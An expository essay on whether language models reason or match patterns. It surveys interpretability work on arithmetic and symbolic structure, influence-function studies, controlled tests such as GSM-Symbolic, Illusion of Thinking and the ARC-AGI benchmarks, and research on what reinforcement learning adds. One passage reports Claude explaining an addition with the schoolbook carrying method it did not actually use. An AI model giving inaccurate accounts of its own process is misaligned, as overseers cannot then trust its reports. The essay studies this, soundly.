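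When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently and processed its input but struggled with more complex silent reasoning. This suggests that multi-step inference depends on a small part of the network's activity, and that much ordinary prediction works without it. The method finds only concepts that a single token can name, and it gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

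### Addition from rough rules

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two sets of features in parallel, rather than the method children learn at school. One set estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. The estimate can be rough, because 95 is the closest number ending in 5 to anything from 91 to 99.

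When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. People often write that explanation, so a model can learn to produce it separately from learning to add. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), calls AI an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms, and the model's way of adding looks like a small example.

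Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a similar arrangement in four other language models. On "226 − 68 =", one neuron in Llama 3 8B responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of all the answers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and the correct answer, 158, gets the highest total score. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce most correct answers. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to a recognisable type of rule, and they call the model's method a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised list of sums.

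The experiment used only sums that the models got right, with numbers small enough to be single tokens. Over that range, a large enough collection of rough rules can be as accurate as an algorithm. Their accuracy should differ on longer numbers, because the school method repeats the same step for each digit, while a neuron for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a twelve-digit sum.

A narrow rule can still have many uses. The feature in Claude for adding 6 and 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements, where the model had to work out the end time of an observation. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year from the volume number and the journal's founding date. Replacing it with the feature for adding 9 and 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. The model had evidently learned something about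 addition that didn't depend on the text looking like a sum.

### Words and their positions

People traditionally expected language and logic, like arithmetic, to require symbols. The meaning of a sentence or a logical formula depends on the positions of its parts. If a network represented "cats chase dogs" by adding up a vector for each word, "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation.

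One solution, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in the late 1980s, is to multiply each word's vector by a vector for its role before adding. Let "cats" be (1, 2) and "dogs" be (3, 1), with (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object. We multiply every number in a word's vector by every number in its role's vector, so each word gives four numbers. Leaving out the verb, which is the same in both sentences, the results are:

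| | Cats chase dogs | Dogs chase cats |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Subject | (1, 0, 2, 0) | (3, 0, 1, 0) |
| Object | (0, 3, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 2) |
| Subject + object | (1, 3, 2, 1) | (3, 1, 1, 2) |

The two sentences now have different representations, and a simple calculation can recover which word was the subject of each. If the vectors were less tidy, the numbers would look meaningless to a person but contain the same structure.

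In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary networks arrive at this scheme by themselves. They proposed a set of roles and fitted a formula of this kind to a network's representations. They then replaced the representations with the formula's output and checked whether the network still gave the right answer. A formula can easily fail this test. In networks trained to reverse a list of letters, the formula worked when the roles were positions counted from the right, but did poorly when they were counted from the left.

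The main test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and three ways of rewriting English sentences. The formula replaced the model's representations of the varying parts of each problem in every layer. When the roles suited the task, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's.

McCoy and colleagues also edited single parts of a representation. In the representation of "The economists stopped the polite tourists", for example, they moved "polite" from the object to the subject. The model then responded as if the economists had been polite. Across 31 types of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time.

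A network might still store "scientist as subject" as one indivisible item, unconnected to "scientist as object". To rule this out, the researchers fitted the formula without certain combinations of word and role, then tested it on those combinations. The formula did much better than chance on all the GPT-OSS tasks except arithmetic, so the model must usually combine words and roles systematically. Nikankin and colleagues found that arithmetic relies on separate rules for particular patterns, which may explain the exception, though noise could also explain it.

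McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks only approximate symbolic systems. In one experiment, they trained a decoder to reconstruct a complex sentence from the representation of the full stop at its end. The decoder got every word right 71% of the time from GPT-OSS's own representations and 96% from the formula's version of them. The model seems to contain the structure that the formula describes, but with noise.

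This is stronger evidence than probing alone, because the model's own answers depend on the structure. But the researchers had to choose the roles themselves, the tasks were narrow, and the study doesn't explain how the network builds these representations. A systematic representation also doesn't guarantee systematic behaviour. Networks often make mistakes when a familiar word appears in an unfamiliar position, and McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop the structure only for combinations they have encountered.

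### Which documents affect an answer

Another way to find out what a model has learned is to ask which training documents made its answer more likely. The direct test is to remove a document, train the model again and compare the answers, but this takes far too much computation. Influence functions use calculus to estimate how the answer would change without retraining the model.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 80 questions and, for each question, ranked 5 million pretraining documents by estimated influence. Half the questions asked for facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain. The other half were simple math problems that the model solved step by step.

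For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematics questions. For the larger model, it appeared for 30% of the factual questions and none of the mathematics questions. The 5 million documents often included some that contained the answers to intermediate steps, but these had little influence.

The influential documents for mathematics questions tended to demonstrate a method. Twenty of the questions asked for the slope of a line between two points. The top 100 documents included code or equations for calculating slopes for 16 of these questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even though the numbers were different. Factual questions showed no such pattern, because a page about Mount Everest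 doesn't help a model answer when a library opened.

The models therefore seem to have learned procedures they could apply to new numbers. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may instead have missed the documents that matter most for reasoning because those documents are so rare. This seems unlikely for subtraction and multiplication of small numbers. The estimates also leave out the later training that taught the models to follow instructions and any changes to the attention parameters. The questions were easy enough for the models to answer reliably, so the result doesn't rule out retrieval on harder problems.

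If procedures are what carries over, training on them directly should help. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that language models trained first on abstract, rule-generated data gained more from later pretraining on ordinary text, code and mathematics.

### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

The most striking evidence on the other side comes from astronomy. Johannes Kepler accurately described the orbits of the planets, but Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained them and also applied to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law. They trained one with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position in new systems.

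They then fine-tuned the model, or trained it a little further, to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy if the model already represented the quantities in Newton's law, but its predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the equation that best described the predicted forces, and it found a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass. A comparison model that was given the true masses, velocities and positions recovered the correct law every time.

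The test may be a little unfair. The force depends on the planets' masses, but the training data contained little information about them, because a light planet and a heavy one follow nearly the same orbit. This doesn't explain, however, why three of the five equations left out distance altogether.

Vafa and colleagues also tested models trained on Othello. They gave random labels to a few boards, fine-tuned the models to predict the labels, and checked whether different move sequences leading to the same board got the same prediction. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 out of 1, no better than an untrained one at 0.71, although training did improve the scores of four other kinds of network. The models tended to treat different boards alike when those boards allowed the same next moves.

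This result is consistent with the earlier interventions, because a model can represent a variable well enough for one purpose without being able to use it readily for another. Li and colleagues showed that a model uses the board to predict legal moves, the task it was trained on. Vafa and colleagues showed that learning this task doesn't make the board the natural starting point for new tasks.

### Patterns and models of the world

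*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether the Othello model exploits superficial statistics or keeps track of the board. The question is fair for Othello, and the interventions show that the model keeps track of the board. But statistical patterns and models of the world are not always alternatives. The network had only lists of moves to learn from, and representing the board was a good way to predict them. The board is a pattern in the data, a latent variable that accounts for a huge number of smaller regularities.

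A more useful measure is how widely a network uses the same variable. The feature for adding 6 and 9 contributes to sums, tables and citations. The orbit model does badly by this measure, because what it learned about positions was little use for predicting forces.

The training task probably explains much of this difference. Othello has too many positions for a model to learn a separate rule for each, so tracking the board greatly improves prediction. Planets on fixed ellipses are predictable from their earlier positions, and the orbit model never had to predict a force. Human text is much more varied than either. The same fact about Texas can help to predict a news report, a quiz answer or an address, so training on text should favour variables with many uses. But a model trained on text can still learn shortcuts, as Claude did when it had both a shortcut to "Austin" and a two-step route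 through Texas. When only one of two such routes gives the right answer, the model's success depends on which has more influence.

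## Controlled tests: what happens on unfamiliar problems

When a model can reach the same answer by a shortcut or a longer method, ordinary questions can't show how much it relies on each. Researchers try to tell the two apart by keeping a problem's structure and changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the names in it or how common the answer is. In the same way, asking someone to work out 8,347 × 2,916 shows whether they know long multiplication or have only memorised the times tables.

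If accuracy falls after such a change, the model was probably relying on patterns that came with the familiar version. Making a problem longer is a less clean test, because even someone using the right method has more chances to make a mistake. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers ran many tests of both kinds, and accuracy usually fell. Most of those models are now obsolete, and the newest models do far better on the tests that have up-to-date scores.

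### Likely and unlikely answers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay here" becomes "fgnl urer". Decoding works the same way whether or not the message makes sense. But McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, found that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, and only 13% when it was improbable.

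We would expect this from a model that decodes the letters unreliably and fills in the rest from its knowledge of English. Suppose the letters favour the true word over a similar one by 10 to 1, but the similar word is 100 times as common in that position. Bayes' rule then favours the wrong word by 10 to 1. Word frequency doesn't affect an exact decoder, because it determines every letter with certainty.

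In 2024 the same group tested o1, OpenAI's first model trained with RL to write a long chain of thought. It did much better than GPT-4, but it was still more accurate and used fewer tokens when the answer was probable.

### Sums with irrelevant details

GSM8K is a set of school maths problems that has been public since 2021, so models may have trained on its questions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates and used each to generate 50 versions with different names and numbers. GPT-4o's average score hardly changed, while some weaker models lost several points. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

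Adding an irrelevant clause lowered accuracy much more. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, which makes 190. The altered version adds that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average, and some models subtracted them to get 185. Across the whole set, accuracy fell by about 65 percentage points for the worst-affected model and by 17.5 for an early version of o1.

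Textbook problems seldom include unnecessary numbers, so the pattern of using every number usually works. A careful reader might also wonder why the problem would mention the small kiwis if their size didn't matter. The test therefore measures both poor reasoning and reasonable guesses about what the question means.

The strongest models of late 2026 don't seem to have published scores on either the cipher test or GSM-Symbolic. Models that can prove open conjectures probably lose few points when a math problem includes an irrelevant detail, such as the size of some kiwis, but this is a guess based on other evidence.

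### Controlling everything the model has seen

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on strings of letters, so that they could be sure which problems were unfamiliar. One operation shifts every letter by 13 places, as in the ROT13 cipher, and the other rotates the string. A problem might combine them, so that ABCD becomes NOPQ and then OPQN, with NOPQ as the chain of thought.

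On new strings with a familiar combination of operations, the models were right every time. When the combination was new, accuracy fell to 0.01%, even though both operations had appeared in other combinations. A little further training on a new combination fixed this. In some cases a model produced the wrong steps but still got the right answer, because shifting and rotating give the same result in either order. Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five.

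So a model can learn to write steps without learning to recombine them. But these models had trained on only a handful of combinations, which did little to favor a general method. The small models that Xie and colleagues trained also needed varied data before they could learn from a prompt. Language models train on far more varied data. Nobody can run an equivalent experiment on a frontier model, because nobody can control its training data in this way.

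A 2023 test did the reverse, keeping a problem's statistics and removing its rule. *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, by Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, used a game on a grid of 49 tiles. Players clicked tiles to uncover all the red ones and as few blue ones as possible. On some boards the red tiles followed a simple rule, such as forming a rectangle or a symmetrical pattern.

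To make matching boards without the rule, the researchers trained a network to predict each tile from all the others. They then had the network redraw random boards, one tile at a time, in 20 sweeps. The redrawn boards had similar statistics to the rule-based ones, including the balance of red and blue. People did better on the rule-based boards, while networks trained with RL to play the game did slightly better on the redrawn ones.

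Kumar and colleagues conclude that people tend to use the rule and networks tend to use the statistics. But a neural network generated the boards that had no rule, so those boards may contain the kind of regularity that other networks learn easily. The networks that played were also small and had practised only this game, so the result may not apply to a language model.

### The Illusion of Thinking

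The best-known dispute about such tests began in June 2025, when Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper about reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. Models had done worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American maths competition, than on the 2024 edition, although human competitors did better in 2025. The models' training data may have included the 2024 questions. The researchers therefore tested models on puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules.

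The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles are Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers change places along a row, and Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

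The main experiments compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its long chain of thought, and compared DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek-V3, which is built on the same underlying model but had less training in reasoning. Each model got 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models often found a correct solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, the long chain of thought clearly helped. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero or nearly zero, although the reasoning models reached that point at slightly larger sizes.

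The reasoning models' chains of thought at first grew longer as the puzzles got larger, then became shorter as the models approached the collapse, even though most of the token budget was still unused. This decline was most pronounced in OpenAI's o3-mini and mildest in Claude. Giving the models the solution algorithm didn't help. On the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, they failed at about the same puzzle size with the algorithm as without it, although following an algorithm ought to be easier than devising one.

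Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models hadn't developed problem-solving abilities that generalise. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the "intellectual whiplash" of reading this critique and then seeing reasoning models win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Why the length of the answer matters

To move a stack of n disks, we have to move the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way, then move the largest, then move the smaller ones back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. One disk takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7, and n disks take 2ⁿ − 1.

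Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, estimates that a model needs about 10 tokens to write down each move:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 10,485,750 |

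A complete solution for 13 disks doesn't fit within a 64,000-token limit, so a model would fail even if its method were correct. Shojaee and colleagues accepted this and removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from a revised version of the paper.

But most of the models collapsed before nine disks, when the answer still needed only a few thousand tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models were cutting their answers short, citing an output in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". That explanation doesn't fit well with the eight-disk results, where the first failure typically came about 40 moves into a 255-move solution. A model that could solve the puzzle and was only shortening its answer would be unlikely to stop there.

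A simpler explanation is that small errors add up, so a steady error rate can look like a sudden failure. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight disks. If it was equally reliable on every move, it got each one right about 99.3% of the time. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution, so the same reliability would give a success rate of about 43% with seven disks and 3% with nine. At 3%, 25 attempts would produce fewer than one success on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did collapse at nine disks.

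Shojaee and colleagues reject a related explanation, that the collapse comes from randomness in how the model chooses tokens. When they made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token, it collapsed slightly earlier, at eight disks. This rules out randomness as the main cause, but not accumulating errors, since a model's most probable token can also be wrong.

Accumulating errors can't explain the results on River Crossing, though. Claude went wrong after about four moves on the puzzle with three pairs of actors and agents, which takes only 11 moves, but was almost perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, which would make this a familiarity effect like the one in the cipher test. Lawsen argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because a simple rule gives the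 next move in the Tower of Hanoi, while other puzzles require a search through alternatives. Both explanations are plausible, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

### Impossible crossings and later reruns

The original paper made a more embarrassing mistake when it gave models zero on puzzles that can't be solved. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three people. The revised paper tests only smaller puzzles and notes that most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs.

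*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) reran the experiments on solvable puzzles only. Reasoning models easily solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs. This falls short of a complete reversal because the large puzzles need a boat for at least four people, which makes them easy. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across, so no actor is ever separated from their agent. The puzzle with three pairs and a boat for two is smaller but much harder.

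In the same rerun, models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could solve it in stages, so limits on output evidently did not fully explain their failures.

Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. The models did very well in a small number of trials, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. As Shojaee and colleagues point out, programs for these puzzles probably appear in the training data, so a model can write one from memory. They had excluded tools such as code because they wanted to test whether the models could carry out the steps themselves.

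In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) did have models carry out the steps, but only one at a time. They gave a small OpenAI model the strategy and the current position of the disks, and asked only for the next move. They repeated the request until the model had given one answer a set number of times more than any other. The system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making more than a million moves without a mistake.

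The original finding still holds, but in a narrower form than the paper's title suggests. Reasoning models from early 2025 could describe the method for the Tower of Hanoi and write a program for it, but they couldn't reliably apply it for hundreds of steps in a single answer. This is still a weakness in explicit inference, and the model's fixed number of layers doesn't explain it, because a chain of thought supplies the extra steps. But Meyerson and colleagues showed that repeated checks can make up for it. A current model working as an agent would normally write and run the program, so the original test is weak evidence of what it can achieve.

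### Puzzles designed to be new

The Tower of Hanoi is more than a century old, so a solver may remember its solution. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet released ARC, a test in which every puzzle follows a different rule, to minimise how much remembering old solutions helps. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. In every pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by deleting everything except the largest shape. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

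In 2024 The Decoder reported Chollet's view that models such as GPT-4o memorise millions of patterns and apply them to new inputs, which works "until you introduce any amount of novelty". Scores at the time supported this view, with GPT-4o getting about 5% on the test, now called ARC-AGI-1. But that December, OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% by using a huge amount of computation on each puzzle.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, followed this with ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The puzzles have the same format, but their rules are harder to work out. Models without training in reasoning scored 0%, and reasoning models scored less than 4%. The foundation also holds a contest for systems that can run on limited hardware, and it reports that the best entry in 2025 scored 24%. The winning systems had trained on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles, so they were already familiar with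 this kind of problem.

A year later, the top scores on both tests are close to the maximum. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Smaller systems have improved too. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winner of the 2026 contest scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, and that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, got 87.22% on that leaderboard with an open model running on four graphics cards. In this system, several agents write candidate programs for transforming the grids, test them, and revise the answers.

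### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of allowed actions. The player isn't told what the objects are, what the actions do or how to win, and can only find out by trying things.

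The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with first-time human players. A model scores 100% only if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline, so a low score may mean that it failed levels or that it finished them using many more actions. At launch, ARC Prize (2026) reported a score of 0.26% for frontier models.

Being good at one kind of unfamiliar problem doesn't guarantee being good at another. For a few months, success on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles carried over very little to the newer ARC-AGI-3. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. Some smaller models still show the same gap. Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

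But some of the gap came from the way the models were tested. The official set-up deleted a model's private reasoning after each move and kept only the notes it had written. A person who forgot their thoughts between turns would have trouble too. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 could keep its reasoning and compress long histories, and it scored 38.3%, according to The Decoder. The Decoder also reports that Chollet considers such settings fair if they are available to every user and weren't developed for this test.

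The foundation now tests models both ways. The third column below shows scores from the standard set-up, with visible notes only, and the fourth shows the best score in the foundation's table.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.72% |
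| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

Within eight months of the launch, the best models went from almost nothing to human efficiency or better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares how many actions the model and people took on each level. When GPT-6 Astra could keep its reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

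Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It invented a compact notation for each game to record where things were, which rules it had found and what it planned to do. For example, the note "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" lists, in order, changes to two coloured mechanisms. When Astra could also run code, it wrote small programs for a maze game with guards and checked the programs' predictions against what happened.

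This looks a lot like the theory-building that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought was beyond neural networks. Other researchers have built the procedure into the software around a model. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against the record of play, and plan with it. In July 2026 this raised the score on the public games to 99% without any change to the models' parameters. Frieder's agents kept files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses, and scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. Evidently some models had the necessary abilities well before they used them without help.

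The results are strong evidence against Chollet's 2024 claim, at least for current systems. Models can now work out the rules of games they haven't played, without being told them. It is less clear how unfamiliar the games are. The foundation keeps many of them private, which prevents a model from memorising solutions, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of similar games. The score counts only a player's actions during the test, not earlier practice.

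The games are also much simpler than most real problems, with deterministic rules and a fixed goal for every level. The foundation doesn't consider a perfect score proof of general intelligence. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas as well as applying known ones.

### People are sensitive to surfaces too

Sensitivity to wording doesn't prove an inability to reason, since most people are sensitive to it too. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told 97 French schoolchildren that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six of them calculated an answer from the numbers. They had learned from their textbooks that a maths problem has a solution and that the numbers in it are there to be used. Much the same pattern led the models to the wrong answer on the kiwi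 problem.

The content of an argument affects how adults judge its logic. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, asked people whether conclusions followed from their premises. People accepted 71% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 10% of those with unbelievable ones. This resembles the cipher result because a plausible answer makes people less careful about the steps.

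Long problems raise the same difficulty, because a single accuracy score can't show whether a model lacks the rule or slipped while applying it. Someone who understands the Tower of Hanoi might still make a mistake while writing out 255 moves by hand. We would put this down to a lapse of attention, and we could check by asking them to explain the rule or look for their own error.

When the foundation says that people can solve every ARC puzzle, it means that each puzzle was solved by at least one person. AI Engineer makes this point about ARC-AGI-2, which more than 400 people tried in San Diego. In ARC-AGI-3, the human baseline for a level is the median for people who completed it, which leaves out those who gave up or ran out of time. GPT-6 Astra was therefore more efficient than people who had succeeded, not just more efficient than a typical player.

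The comparison is still not exact. The models could write notes, while the human players had no scratch pad. But the players could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, which models in the standard set-up could not do.

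## Training experiments: what reinforcement learning adds

The best models on the ARC tests went through RL after pretraining. RL might teach a model to make inferences that it couldn't make before, or it might only make the model more reliable at using methods it had already learned from human text. In the second case, human data would still limit what the model could solve, however long the RL lasted.

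### Sampling, checking and adjusting

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. For a maths problem, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, it runs the model's code on a set of tests.

The model writes several solutions to the same problem, typically 8 or 16, and the checker marks each one right or wrong. Gradient descent then makes the tokens of the right solutions slightly more probable and those of the wrong ones slightly less probable. The process repeats with other problems, and nobody has to write solutions for the model to copy.

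A popular version called GRPO compares each solution with the others in its batch. If two out of eight are right, the average mark is 0.25, so each right solution scores 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. After rescaling, these scores set the size and direction of the adjustments. If all eight solutions are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model therefore has to solve a problem occasionally before this method can make it do so often.

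Grading a solution right or wrong gives a model at most one bit of information, even when the solution is thousands of tokens long. In pretraining, a single token of ordinary prose can carry several bits. RL is therefore a very slow way to teach a model a language or a branch of mathematics from scratch. But because the grade depends on whether the answer is correct, it can teach a model which of its existing methods work.

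### Success in many tries

To find out whether a model can solve a problem at all, researchers give it many tries. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k tries is right. If the model succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 0.95¹⁰⁰ (about 0.6%) chance of failing 100 times in a row, so its pass@100 is about 99.4%.

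Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and it can rise while pass@100 falls. Here is an invented example with two problems:

| | Problem A, per try | Problem B, per try | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99.4% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

RL has made this model nine times as accurate, but the model can now solve only one of the two problems.

### Base models catch up

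*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared open models, most of them with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions trained with RLVR, using tests of mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RL-trained models did better on a single try, but the original models caught up after tens or hundreds of tries and then overtook them. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 tries than its RL-trained version did.

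During one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. On the 2024 AIME competition, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the RL-trained model could. In a check on only two problems, the base model also gave the RL-trained model's solutions about the same probability as its own more likely solutions.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the base model sets the limit on what it can solve.

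Lucky guesses could weaken this argument. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 tries. The researchers therefore read the base model's solutions to the problems it seldom got right. It had found at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems from the school-level set GSM8K, and to 5 of 6 from AIME. Base models also caught up on programming problems, where a guess has almost no chance of passing every test. So guessing probably explains only a small part of the result.

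The same study found that a small model could learn to solve more problems by training on solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. This method, called distillation, raised pass@k at every k. The small model could evidently learn methods that it had not learned through RL. But DeepSeek-R1 had also gone through RL after pretraining, so we can't tell whether the methods in its solutions came from pretraining or from RL.

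### Gains hidden by losses

Several replies appeared in 2025. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia suspected that earlier training runs had been too short and too narrow. Using a method they called ProRL, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles, and took precautions to keep its answers varied. They reported that the trained model solved some problems the original model never solved, no matter how many tries the original had.

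Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted a try as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, with another language model judging the reasoning. By this measure, the RL-trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME even when k, the number of tries per problem, was large. This suggests that base models reach some right answers through bad reasoning, though the result depends on how well the judge detects mistakes.

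*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) explains how RL could teach a model to solve new problems while its pass@256 falls. Suppose a model solves a problem once in eight tries. If that is its true success rate, its pass@256 is already practically 100%. More training on the problem can barely raise this number, but it keeps concentrating the model's probability on a few solutions that were already likely. Most of the training goes to problems like this one.

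In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 7,500 maths problems, going through the whole set 20 times. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average accuracy on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved. Extra training of this kind looks harmful, which seems to contradict ProRL. The difference may be that ProRL used a much wider range of problems and took steps to keep the model's range of answers from narrowing.

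Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems that the model had just failed in all eight attempts. Unlike GRPO, their method could learn from these batches, by making the failed solutions less probable. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder tests. A refined version of the method increased it from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 2025 AIME, or from 16 to 19 of the 30 problems. On the other three tests, the gain over the base model was at most 0.4 percentage points.

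These results are decent evidence that RL can make new problems solvable in practice. They can't show that the base model could never have solved them, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 tries on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

RL can also make a model lose the ability to solve problems that it rarely solves. A model that succeeds 2% of the time will almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 256 tries, but if it trains on batches of eight tries, 85% of them will contain no correct solution to learn from. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that models easily lose the ability to solve such problems during training, and proposes keeping the model close to its original behaviour on them.

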